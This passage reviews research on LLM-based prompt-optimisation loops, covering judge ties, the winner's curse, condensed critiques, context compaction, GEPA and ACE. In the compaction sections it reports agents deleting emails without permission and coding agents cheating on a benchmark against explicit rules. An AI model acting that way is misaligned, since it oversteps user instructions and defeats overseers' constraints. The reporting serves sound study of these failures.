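Recovery was within six percentage points of the within-question correlation for every judge, so the formula works quite well despite its assumptions. GPT-5.2's result also shows that recovery isn't always low. These are all older models, and current ones may do better, but a team would need to measure the within-input correlation on its own task to find out.

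### Ties

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same question. The reference scores tied in only 16.1% of those pairs. When the top scores tie, the program has to choose at random. If four answers deserve 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives each of them 85, the chosen answer will deserve 0.74 on average. Adjusting the scores afterwards can't fix this, because any adjustment that keeps them in the same order also keeps the ties.

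A judge that gives two answers the same score can often pick the better one when asked to compare them directly. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers this way. Ties fell from 59.8% with separate scores to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are for a choice between two answers, and both are raised by 500 easy pairs that included an unhelpful answer. The more informative result is that GPT-5 chose correctly in 78.5% of the 3,662 pairs that had tied on separate scores although the reference preferred one answer.

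The advantage disappeared when Landesberg had judges choose among four answers by comparing every possible pair. GPT-5 recovered 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores, while GPT-4.1 mini recovered 12.3% and 26.2%, respectively. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. But the samples were only 40 and 100 questions, and GPT-5's 79.8% is far above the 21.0% in the main test, so we can't tell from these results which format is better.

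Averaging five scores per answer is another way to break ties. In a test on 500 questions, it cut ties for first place from 99% of questions to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking a tie helps only if the judge has some information about which candidate is better.

### Eight versions of one table

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested judging inside a loop where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted a picture of a table into HTML and judged the result. This loop revises the HTML rather than the prompt, but the judge still has to rank slightly different versions without a correct answer to consult, as it would at an acceptance gate.

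Kim used 476 tables from FinTabNet, which is drawn from the annual reports of large American companies, and 272 from OmniDocBench, which ranges from academic papers to handwritten notes. The model produced a first version of each table and seven revisions. Before each revision, the judge compared the latest version with the picture, scored it from 0 to 100 and listed up to five errors. Kim measured quality with TEDS, a deterministic metric that treats each table as a tree and counts the edits needed to turn it into the reference table. A TEDS of 1 means a perfect match. The loop had no access to TEDS or the reference tables.

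On FinTabNet, average TEDS fell from 0.792 to 0.772 over the eight iterations. On OmniDocBench it rose by a negligible 0.002, but only because gains and losses cancelled out: 26% of the tables got worse and 21% got better. Better versions did exist. Choosing the best of the eight every time would have raised the average by 0.019 on FinTabNet and 0.026 on OmniDocBench. Kim calculated how much of this each selection rule recovered, using the first version as the base:

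| Version kept | Recovery, FinTabNet | Recovery, OmniDocBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0% | 0% |
| Highest score, earliest if tied | −33.2% | 27.7% |
| Highest score, random if tied | −74.4% | 21.5% |
| Highest score, latest if tied | −96.4% | 20.2% |
| Random | −76.8% | 10.0% |
| Last | −107.9% | 7.8% |

Negative recovery means that the judge's choices were worse on average than the first version. On FinTabNet, stopping after one attempt would have been better than using any of the rules based on the judge's scores. On OmniDocBench, the judge's choices achieved 20% to 28% of the available improvement.

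Ties again explain part of the failure. The judge gave the same score to 49.1% of the pairs of differing versions on FinTabNet and 37.5% on OmniDocBench. Among pairs at least 0.05 apart on TEDS, it still tied 42.2% and 23.6%, respectively. About four in five of its scores were 95 or higher. Many of the choices were therefore made by the tie-breaking rule, which picked the earliest version. Since quality on FinTabNet tended to fall with each revision, this rule helped however well the judge scored the versions. Recovery on FinTabNet, measured against a random choice as in Landesberg's study, was 24.5% with this rule. Kim's averages imply that it would have been only about 2% with ties broken at random.

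But GPT-5.4 nano, which tied on only 6.4% of the differing pairs, did no better. Its choices were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Kim tried five judge configurations on FinTabNet, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the correlation between score and TEDS never exceeded 0.13. Direct comparison, which had helped so much with Landesberg's pairs, agreed with TEDS 48–49% of the time, no better than chance. The original judge's rankings were also unstable. When Kim had it score the versions of 39 tables three more times, the same versions came top in all three runs for only 41% of the tables.

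### Demanding a bigger lead

If small score differences are mostly noise, one precaution is to accept a revision only when it wins by a wide margin. Kim replayed the stored versions under rules that required a lead of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 points over the last accepted version.

On FinTabNet, none of these margins beat keeping the first version. Requiring a 20-point lead replaced 12 of the 476 tables and lowered average TEDS by 0.002, while requiring 60 points or more replaced none and left the average unchanged. On OmniDocBench, the 20-point rule replaced 27 tables and raised the average by 0.0116, a recovery of 44.5%. This was better than the judge's other results, but Kim chose the margin after seeing how all of them performed. A team with no reference tables could not tell which dataset its own documents resembled.

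### What damaged the tables

The judge's comments may have caused the losses. In one example, the judge flagged a section label in an ordinary first-column cell, and the generator turned the label into a merged header across the whole table, although the reference table had it in an ordinary cell. Kim audited a sample of the judge's complaints and found that 12 of the 13 about the tables with the largest losses contradicted the reference.

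Removing the comments left the average damage unchanged. In a control run, the generator received its previous version and a general request to improve it, with no score or list of errors. On the 99 tables that completed both runs, average TEDS fell by 0.0122 both with and without the comments, so a request to improve a table that was already right could be enough to spoil it. The generator changed something in 46% of revisions with comments, against 16% without. The comments helped some tables and harmed others by similar amounts.

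Kim then added an instruction to keep the previous HTML unless the picture gave clear evidence for a change, and compared rewrites with and without it. Both groups started from the same first versions and received no comments. The instruction reduced the number of tables with severe losses (more than 0.10 on TEDS) from 17 to 4 on FinTabNet and from 6 to 2 on OmniDocBench, though the OmniDocBench difference could be chance. It didn't improve average quality. The protection also seems fragile, because in a smaller test on 99 FinTabNet tables that kept the judge's comments, 12.1% had severe losses with the instruction and 11.1% without it.

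The reduction in severe losses is better established than the average damage. When Kim later reran the condition without comments or the preserving instruction, the average loss of 0.0122 did not recur. Kim couldn't determine why, but suspects differences between the servers that ran the model.

### How far the table results apply

Kim limits the conclusions to judges without a reference and excludes tasks with checkable answers, such as code with automated tests. The study measures quality as similarity to one dataset's way of writing tables, so TEDS counts the merged header as an error even though some readers might find it clearer. Kim didn't ask people to rate the tables, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements about format, though they would still be mistakes for a company whose software expects a particular format.

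The loop can also help when the first attempt is poor. Kim repeated the experiment with five other generators on 100 FinTabNet tables, keeping the same judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 0.57 on TEDS and gained 0.092, and the judge's choices beat random ones under all three tie-breaking rules. Kimi K2.6 started at 0.86 and lost 0.064. A judge may well notice gross errors but miss subtle ones. If prompt loops follow the same pattern, the judge's choices will be most useful in the early rounds and become less reliable as the prompt improves.

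More specific criteria may help too. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models produce between 4 and 40 answers to each medical or scientific question, and gave the judge a separate rubric for each question. The judge's choice scored higher than a single answer in all 32 settings, and the average gain grew from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40. A larger model measured these gains using the same rubrics, so they partly reflect agreement between the two models on how to apply them. The rubrics also gave the judge some of the information that a reference answer would.

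### From one output to a whole prompt

A gate that compares prompts has an advantage over a judge choosing a single output because it can average over many cases. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* does this by counting how often each prompt wins.

Suppose a new prompt gives a better output on 60% of cases and a worse one on 40%, and the judge identifies the better output 60% of the time. The new prompt will win 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the comparisons. With a perfect judge it would win 60%. Putting the expected win rate two standard errors above 50% takes about 100 cases with the perfect judge and about 2,500 with the weak one. A loop with a few dozen cases is therefore unlikely to detect this improvement. Even thousands of cases won't help if the judge favours one prompt's outputs because of their length.

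### The best of ten equal prompts

Even a perfect grader gives a misleading score to a prompt that wins by luck. Suppose ten prompts all have a true pass rate of 70%, and a program tests each of them on 20 cases. The measured pass rate of any one prompt has a standard deviation of

```
√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.102
```

or about ten percentage points. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so we should expect the winner to score about 70 + 1.54 × 10.2, or 86%. An exact calculation, which allows for the fact that passes come in whole numbers, gives 85%, or 17 out of 20. If the starting prompt scored its true 70%, the log would show a gain of 15 points from switching to a prompt that is no better.

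With 200 cases per prompt, the winner would average about 75%. The calculation treats the ten results as independent. If all the prompts run on the same cases, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it on tasks with checkable answers, where no judge could add its own errors. They ran GEPA with 16 or 256 validation cases and tested the prompts it returned on 600 held-out cases. On a task that sorts bank customers' questions by topic, the gain was 18.8 points on the 16 validation cases but only 1.2 on the held-out cases. On another classification task, the apparent gain was 38.8 points and the real one 19.2. With 256 validation cases, the apparent and real gains differed by at most three points. The larger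 set made GEPA's reported gains more accurate but didn't produce clearly better prompts, partly because each candidate had to be tested on more cases and GEPA could try fewer of them.

Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final prompts on 64 fresh cases removed the average exaggeration in their own loops. Individual estimates were still typically off by about six points, as large as many of the gains a team would be trying to detect.

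## Condensing many grades into one message

The loop condenses a batch of grades into one number per prompt for the acceptance gate and a short text for the rewriter. Either step can misrepresent what needs fixing, even if every grade is right.

An average hides rare failures. Suppose a prompt scores 0.80 on each of 100 cases, and a new version scores 0.84 on 95 of them but 0.10 on the other five. The average rises to 0.803, so a gate based only on the average accepts the new version despite the drop from 0.80 to 0.10 on five cases.

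Condensing critiques can also lose details or whole comments. For example, a judge might write about case 31 that the section contains a table and the summary may have left out some of the table's units. A summariser could turn this into "Always include units". The rewriter then wouldn't know which case the comment came from, that it concerned tables, or that the judge was unsure. If no other case had the problem, the summariser might leave the comment out.

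### Four grades in the OpenAI notebook

The notebook by Kwatra and colleagues prints the four graders' results for one trial summary. Two of the printed verdicts don't match the pass marks that the notebook itself sets:

| Grader | Score | Pass mark | Printed verdict | Verdict under the pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical names | 0.50 | 0.80 | Fail | Fail |
| Length | 0.80 | 0.85 | Pass | Fail |
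| Similarity | 0.91 | 0.85 | Pass | Pass |
| Judge | 0.80 | 0.85 | Pass | Fail |

The loop accepts a summary if at least 75% of the graders pass it or if its average score is at least 0.85. The average here is 0.75, so acceptance depends on how many graders pass the summary. According to the printed verdicts, three of the four do, so the loop would accept a summary that apparently lacks half the chemical names, and no rewrite would follow. Under the stated pass marks, only the similarity grader passes it, so the loop would reject it.

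The printed results probably come from an earlier version of the graders, because the published length grader would give the 80-word summary 1.0, not the printed 0.8. With that score, two graders would pass and the average would be 0.80, which is still a fail.

The chemical score of 0.5 is also less alarming than it looks. The grader searches the section for names from a fixed list and finds only two, "Water" and "P", the symbol for phosphorus, which it matches in words such as "Pyruvate". The summary contains a capital P but spells "water" with a small w, so it scores one out of two. The drug substance doesn't count, because the list and the section write its name differently. If the summary failed, the rewriter would receive a message that some chemical names were missing. It would probably change the prompt to require more chemical detail, even though only the capitalisation of "water"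 had lowered the score.

The judge commented that this summary was missing key information but still passed it. The rewriter would therefore never see the comment, even if other graders made the summary fail.

When a summary fails the length grader, the grader returns a stock sentence that leaves out the 100-word target and whether the summary was too long or too short. The main loop ended with a prompt requiring a near-copy of the source. GEPA, whose rewriter gets its feedback from the same function, ended with a prompt for a summary of about 60 words. The length grader would score a 60-word summary 0.8, just below the pass mark. Neither rewriter seems to have inferred the target.

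Counting passes also discards how badly a grader failed a summary. On the first section, version 0 of the prompt failed with an average of 0.805, while version 2 passed with 0.762. On the last section, version 5 passed with a total of exactly 3.000 out of 4. A word-for-word copy of a section of 220 words or more would get zero for length and full marks for names and similarity, so its total would also be 3.000 if the judge gave it full marks. The log doesn't show the separate scores, so it is only a guess that version 5's summary was such a copy, but the rule would accept one every time.

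### A total that favours the most-tested version

The notebook's code also adds up each version's scores across the sections and prints the version with the highest total. The published log gives these figures:

| Version | Sections tested | Total score | Average per grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3.218 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.881 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.498 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.396 | 0.80 |
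| 4 | 1 | 2.736 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3 | 9.630 | 0.80 |

Versions 0, 3 and 5 have practically the same average. Version 5 has the highest total because the loop tested it three times, and the two-sentence starting prompt did as well on the one section it was tested on. The number of tests is some evidence of quality, since a version stays in use only while it passes. But an excellent version that first appeared on the last section would have too few tests to reach a high total. Comparing averages isn't fair either, because the versions ran on different sections. Every version would need to run on the same sections.

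The flaw did no harm in the published run because neither this loop nor the notebook's variant that also compares models chooses the final prompt by its total. It could do harm in a loop that followed the explanatory text.

### Merging a hundred critiques

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combee*, tested something close to the condensing step of a prompt loop. They used ACE, a method in which one model writes a reflection on each attempt at a task and another merges the reflections into a list of advice in the prompt. On Formula, a set of financial calculations, merging one reflection at a time produced 264 pieces of advice and 87.0% accuracy, while merging 100 at a time produced 21 pieces and 72.5% accuracy. On FiNER, which asks a model to label figures in company filings, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.6%.

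The merging model kept broad reminders and dropped specific advice, such as rounding rules and unusual cases of a particular formula. The reflections all fitted into the model's input, so the software had not cut them off. In the list built one reflection at a time, 19 pieces of advice received at least three "helpful" marks while the target model used them, compared with none in the list built from batches of 100.

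Li and colleagues got 85.5% on Formula with batches of 84 when they merged the reflections in small groups and then merged the results. They also put a copy of each reflection in another group, so that the model had two chances to notice it. Summarising each reflection before merging gave only 72.5% with the same batch size. The loss with larger batches therefore seems to come from asking a model to merge too many reflections at once, and from shortening them beforehand, rather than from updating the prompt less often.

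Some merging can help. On AppWorld, where an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps, the average score was 58.1 with one reflection at a time, 65.4 with ten and 55.7 with forty. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) found that reflecting on three records together, rather than separately, raised results on two harder sets of tasks by 4.6 and 9.4 points but lowered them on an easier one by 3.6. The paper suggests that reading records together helps when the failures have something in common and does harm when each needs its own correction.

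Disagreement between critics is another difficulty, and the evidence comes from scientific peer review. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) found that a model combining several reviews relied heavily on the overall ratings and often neglected the detailed comments. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), when reviewers fundamentally disagree, models often produce a diluted compromise. If one judge wants shorter summaries and another wants fuller ones, the rewriter may receive advice to be concise yet comprehensive, which helps with neither.

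### Giving the rewriter the full records

A loop could also skip the summary and let the rewriter read everything. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, had a coding agent revise the program around a model, including its prompts and memory, for a text-classification task. They varied what the agent could read about earlier attempts:

| Available to the rewriter | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
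| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores and model-written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Scores and full records | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The summaries added almost nothing to the scores. *MoMHa* (2026), which also optimises the program around a model, suggests that a summary can hide which of several model calls caused a failure. The full records can be far too long to read from start to finish, so the agent searched them. This comparison covers one rewriter, Claude Opus 4.6, and one kind of task.

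How much the records matter also depends on what the rewriter already knows. In *Simplicity is Enough*, showing a GPT-5 rewriter only the overall score lowered the final score by at most two points on four public benchmarks. On a company's meeting-scheduling task, the final score fell from 71.1% to 36.1%, below the original prompt's 51.4%. The paper's explanation is that GPT-5 had learned enough about the public tasks in training to write good prompts without seeing the failures.

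A weaker rewriter, GPT-4.1 mini, did much worse without the details even on a public benchmark. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, it reached 68.5% with full access and 39.3% with only the overall score. Adding each case's score and the grader's comments on failures, but not the questions or the records of the attempts, did not help, and it reached 36.1%.

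Summaries help when most of the original text is clutter. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025) describes a system that writes code for a specialised chip and uses a model to summarise the compiler's error logs, which can run to thousands of tokens. Without the summariser, the success rate fell from 55.3% to 48.2% with one model but only from 72.0% to 71.5% with another.

### Rules that disappear

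Summaries of conversations provide more precise measurements of what gets dropped than summaries of grades do. When an agent's session grows too long for the model's input, the software replaces the history with a summary, which is called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that was asked to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue, and it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed even when the instruction was in the model's input.

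In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted such constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and on average 17% survived one compaction. Rules about how to reach an answer, rather than what it should contain, survived least often.

The test is harsh in that one of its three collections joins about 128 separate chats into each history, so a summariser might reasonably drop an instruction from the first chat as no longer applicable. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems.

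A prompt loop usually condenses much less text. Fifty 100-word critiques come to roughly 7,000 tokens, and in one collection, summaries of 10,000-token histories kept about 90% of constraints. The 17% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for a small batch of critiques. This kind of loss is still relevant, because critiques often contain similar conditions, such as "shorten this, except where the section lists doses".

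### From "may" to "is"

A summary can also keep a statement but change how certain it sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in scientific and medical texts. In one example, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, but a small Qwen model's paraphrase presented it as the cause.

When five models paraphrased single sentences, they changed the expressed certainty in 38% to 64% of scientific findings and 24% to 38% of radiology sentences. Most of the models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which lowered it more often than it raised it in the medical texts.

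When the models worked with whole scientific abstracts, which is closer to what a summariser does, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims. Increases were between 3 and 11 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues regard the results for whole documents as preliminary because they haven't fully validated the measure on long texts. Even with single sentences, people agreed only weakly on which of two sounded more certain, with an alpha of about 0.25. GPT-5.4 mini, which made the measurements, matched the human consensus better than the average person did.

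Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of medical sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. In the scientific texts, most of the change happened in the first round. The full chain of paraphrases resembles a loop that keeps summarising its own earlier summaries, whereas condensing fresh critiques each time is closer to the first round alone.

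Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty cut the share of altered scientific paraphrases only from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so the instructions reduced the bias towards one direction more than they reduced the errors.

None of these texts were critiques, but if summarisers treat critiques the same way, a judge's comment that a summary "may" omit a dose will often reach the rewriter as a statement that it does. The rewriter would then add a firm rule to fix a problem that may not exist.

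### Why benchmark scores barely change

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) found that compaction had little effect on recent models' scores on long tasks, despite how much information it loses. The agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt software and trained small models. Some runs triggered compaction at 160,000 tokens, which meant 15 to 28 compactions per run for the GPT models. Others triggered it at up to 380,000 tokens, which meant two or fewer on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same either way on reproducing papers and rebuilding software, but the results on training small models were too noisy to interpret.

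The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with the lowest threshold, scoring 0.38 at reproducing papers, compared with about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. The method of compaction could also matter. Deleting the record of GPT-5.4's reasoning before summarising lowered its score on the papers from 0.59 to 0.43. The tests covered only a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per setting.

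The same summaries lost rules. The software task had three rules against cheating, which barred the agent from copying the original program, going online, or building on the original instead of writing its own version. The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of these rules, despite an instruction to keep constraints. Across all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 of the rules and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. The missing rules can't explain why agents began to cheat, since cheating started before the first compaction.

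Both results hold because the benchmark score depends mostly on information the agent can recover. Its code and notes stay on disk, where it can reread them after compaction. A rule that appeared only in the conversation is lost if the summary omits it, and testing whether the finished program works won't reveal the loss.

Salle and colleagues found the same division in 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. The summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 constraints. They dropped only 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the instructions on what to leave alone.

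This 81% differs from the other study's 17% partly because the two studies defined constraints differently. Wang and colleagues counted only constraints on how to carry out a task, while over a third of the constraints in the real sessions described the product itself. The studies also used different models and software, and Wang and colleagues used mostly smaller open models.

In a prompt loop, the target model's outputs correspond to the files on disk. A rewriter given these outputs may find a fault that the summary left out, just as GPT-5 could use its knowledge of public benchmarks, but it can't recover an exception that appeared only in a critique. If the scoring doesn't test that exception, losing it won't lower the score.

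Wang and colleagues found that copying such rules into a separate list preserved them much better than asking the summariser to remember them. They had a small model read each user message, copy out any constraints and attach the list to the finished summary. The lists contained 90% to 95% of the constraints. On the collection of joined chats, asking the summariser to look out for constraints preserved fewer than 40%. A loop could similarly use plain code to pass exceptions and case numbers to the rewriter unchanged, though Wang and colleagues tested the idea only on conversations and agent sessions.

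## Rewriting the prompt

The rewriter usually receives the current prompt, some records of what the target model did with it, and the feedback. In GEPA, each record includes the input, the model's reasoning and output, the score, and any text from the grader. Under a fixed template, the rewriter must work out what the task is, copy specialised facts into the new instructions in case the target model doesn't have them later, and keep any strategy that seems to work generally. It then returns a complete new prompt.

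A complete rewrite can reorganise the prompt and remove contradictions, but an old instruction survives only if the rewriter copies it. The rewriter can instead return small edits (additions, deletions and replacements) that ordinary code applies, as in SkillOpt. The rest of the prompt stays the same, but conflicting rules can accumulate. ACE, which turns reflections into a list of advice, mostly adds entries and leaves the existing ones alone.

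Evolutionary search keeps a pool of prompts rather than a single one, and chooses which to revise next. Each revision can be a patch or a complete rewrite. GEPA combines evolutionary search with complete rewrites.

### GEPA step by step

Agrawal and colleagues give the algorithm in full. For a single prompt, it works like this:

1. Divide the training cases into a feedback set, which the rewriter may read, and a selection set, which supplies only scores.
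2. Score the starting prompt on every case in the selection set and put it in the pool.
3. Choose a parent prompt from the pool.
4. Run the parent on a few feedback cases (three in the experiments) and collect the records, scores and comments.
5. Ask the rewriter for a new prompt.
6. Run the new prompt on the same three cases, and discard it unless its average score is higher than the parent's.
7. If it passes, add it to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.
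8. Repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

When a system contains several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and another for summarising the results, GEPA revises them one at a time, in rotation. Because step 6 uses only three cases, many of its comparisons will come down to luck, so most of the filtering has to happen on the selection set. Running prompts on that set also uses most of the compute.

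The rule for choosing a parent is the most distinctive part. Suppose the pool contains three prompts with these scores on four selection cases:

| Prompt | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 |

A greedy program would always revise B, which has the highest average. GEPA finds the top prompt for each case, then drops any prompt if another does at least as well on every case and better on at least one. It picks one of the remaining prompts to revise at random, with probability proportional to the number of cases each one leads. A leads three cases and B leads one, so GEPA has a 75% chance of revising A. C leads none, so it can't be picked. If the run ended here, GEPA would still return B.

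On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, the starting prompts averaged 48.8%. Always revising the top prompt raised the average to 54.9%, and beam search with four prompts reached 54.0%. GEPA's rule reached 61.3%.

### What GEPA gained

The main tests covered six tasks. These are the results with GPT-4.1 mini, as percentages:

| Task | What the score measures | Starting prompt | TextGrad | GEPA |
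| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | Correct answers to questions that need several articles | 38.0 | 62.3 | 69.0 |
| HoVer | Finding the documents needed to check a claim | 46.3 | 47.7 | 51.7 |
| IFBench | Obeying precise constraints on an answer | 47.8 | 48.6 | 52.7 |
| PUPA | Answer quality and protection of private details | 78.6 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 | Correct answers to competition maths problems | 49.3 | 46.7 | 59.3 |
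| LiveBench-Math | Correct answers to maths problems | 58.2 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | | 53.0 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

With Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2% to 54.9%. Training the model's weights by reinforcement learning reached 48.9%, although it ran the tasks 24,000 times and GEPA ran them about 3,900 times on average. Reinforcement learning did better on AIME, at 38% against 32%. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen, used unchanged, also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, so much of their content wasn't specific to one model.

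One prompt in the HotpotQA system originally told the model, in one sentence, to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first search. GEPA's version explained that the first search often covers only part of the question, and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

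Code can check the results on five of the six tasks. PUPA is the exception because its score includes the quality of the response, which has no single correct answer. The feedback was also unusually informative. On HotpotQA, it listed the relevant documents that the search had missed. These gains therefore show how well a rewriter can do with reliable feedback, which a judge with no reference answer may not provide.

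### Do critiques act like gradients?

If critiques worked like gradients in ordinary training, wrong answers in the training data should produce misleading critiques and worse prompts. In December 2025, Melcer and colleagues tested this by deliberately supplying wrong answers.

Melcer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three datasets: GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions), Web of Lies (puzzles about who is telling the truth) and Multistep Arithmetic (problems with invented operators). Each run used 30 training questions in batches of three. To produce the wrong answers, they took the next option on the list in GPQA, made up a random answer in Web of Lies, and added a random whole number between −10 and 10 in the arithmetic. They ran each setting 30 times without validation, accepting every new prompt, and five times with validation, testing three candidates per batch.

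Wrong training answers caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of the 12 comparisons. Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the prompts mostly gained help with the task's format and general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers within the length limit, rather than insights from particular questions. Even a mistaken critique can lead to such useful advice.

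But an experiment that is too small can also miss a real effect. The probability of detecting a large loss (0.8 standard deviations of the variation between runs), known as statistical power, was 0.79 for the comparisons without validation and 0.12 for those with it. The validated trials would have missed even a large loss 88% of the time, so they provide very little evidence. The other trials are reasonable evidence against a large loss, but they can't rule out a smaller one.

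Other results also fit poorly with the analogy. Accuracy on the same 30 questions was no higher after ten passes than after one, whereas ordinary training would eventually start to memorise them. When the supplied answers were consistently wrong, the rewritten prompts didn't lead the model to give those answers either. Melcer and colleagues also replaced the chain of critiques with a single request to improve the prompt. This made a significant difference only on Web of Lies without validation, where the chain worked better.

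Without validation, removing the answers altogether reduced accuracy on Web of Lies. Wrong answers were more useful than none, perhaps because they still show what form an answer should take.

One of the best prompts for Web of Lies came from a judge's mistake. The judge concluded that three characters were all telling the truth, although the puzzle didn't contain enough information to decide about one of them. The rewriter turned this critique into a rule that these puzzles always have definite answers and that the model should never accept "unknown" prematurely. The rule is false, but it raised accuracy because the target model answered "unknown" far too often. When the feedback used the real answers, the prompts usually gained softer advice to try several approaches first, and the model often answered "unknown" anyway. The false rule would lower accuracy on puzzles where "unknown" was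 often correct.

Feedback still helped in several settings. A rewriter given only the prompt and told to improve it raised accuracy on GPQA and the arithmetic but not on Web of Lies. Revision with feedback did better than this on the arithmetic, with and without validation, and on Web of Lies without validation. Rephrasing the prompt had no significant effect. Giving the rewriter the model's attempts can therefore help even if the individual answers add little.

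In a follow-up on Web of Lies, using validation to choose among five candidate prompts worked significantly better than accepting every new prompt, but validating a single candidate did not. The benefit here seems to have come more from having several chances to find a good prompt than from rejecting bad ones.

### Critiques that reach the wrong prompt

When a system has several steps, the critique also has to target the prompt that caused the problem. In *TextResNet*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied TextGrad to a five-step system for answering HotpotQA questions. The F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 33.9 before optimisation to 24.9 after it. They blame critiques that mix up the errors of different steps. For instance, if the search returns the wrong article, the critique may call for changes to the step that writes the answer, and the rewriter then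 damages a prompt that was working.

Their method separates criticism of a step from criticism of its input and sends each to the right step. It reached 46.2. When Huang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, the largest gain, 8.5 points, came from concentrating revisions on the steps with the most errors of their own. Making each step add to its input rather than replace it gained 7.3 points, separating the critiques gained 4.5, and sending them to the right step gained only another 1.0.

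DSPy reached 44.9 on the same system with MIPRO, an optimiser that searches for combinations of instructions and worked examples. TextGrad doesn't always do poorly on HotpotQA. It raised accuracy from 38.0% to 62.3% in the tests by Agrawal and colleagues, which used a different system. The design of the system may matter as much as the method for revising it.

### When a rewrite throws knowledge away

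A complete rewrite can erase in one step what a loop has learned over many rounds. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual and a sudden form of this loss. The gradual form, called brevity bias, is a tendency for repeated optimisation to produce short, generic prompts. In earlier research on generating software tests, for example, optimisers kept producing nearly the same instruction, "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

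They call the sudden form context collapse, and observed it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model keeps notes on useful strategies and rewrites all of them at every step. They tested it on AppWorld's simulated apps:

| | Length of notes (tokens) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No notes | 0 | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 | 57.1% |

The model discarded over 99% of the notes in a single rewrite, and the agent then did worse than it had with no notes.

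This was one case study, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen. Dynamic Cheatsheet also used the new notes immediately, whereas an acceptance gate might have rejected them. Rewriting can also make prompts longer. The main loop in the OpenAI notebook turned two sentences into a page of rules, and GEPA expanded its one-sentence search prompt into detailed instructions.

ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) avoids complete rewrites by storing advice as separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counters for how often it has helped or harmed. The target model attempts a task and marks the entries that helped or misled it. A second model draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into a few new entries. Plain code then adds these to the list and updates the counters. It also compares entries by meaning and removes duplicates, so the list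 can shrink without a model having to reproduce all of it.

Zhang and colleagues compared ACE with GEPA using DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model. FiNER and Formula are the financial tasks on which batching reflections lost detail, and DDXPlus tests medical diagnosis. The AppWorld figures average four measures of success, so they aren't comparable with those in the collapse example. All figures are percentages:

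| Task | Starting prompt | GEPA | ACE with correct answers | ACE without correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 46.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| FiNER | 70.7 | 73.5 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 71.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| DDXPlus | 75.2 | 76.4 | 90.2 | not reported |

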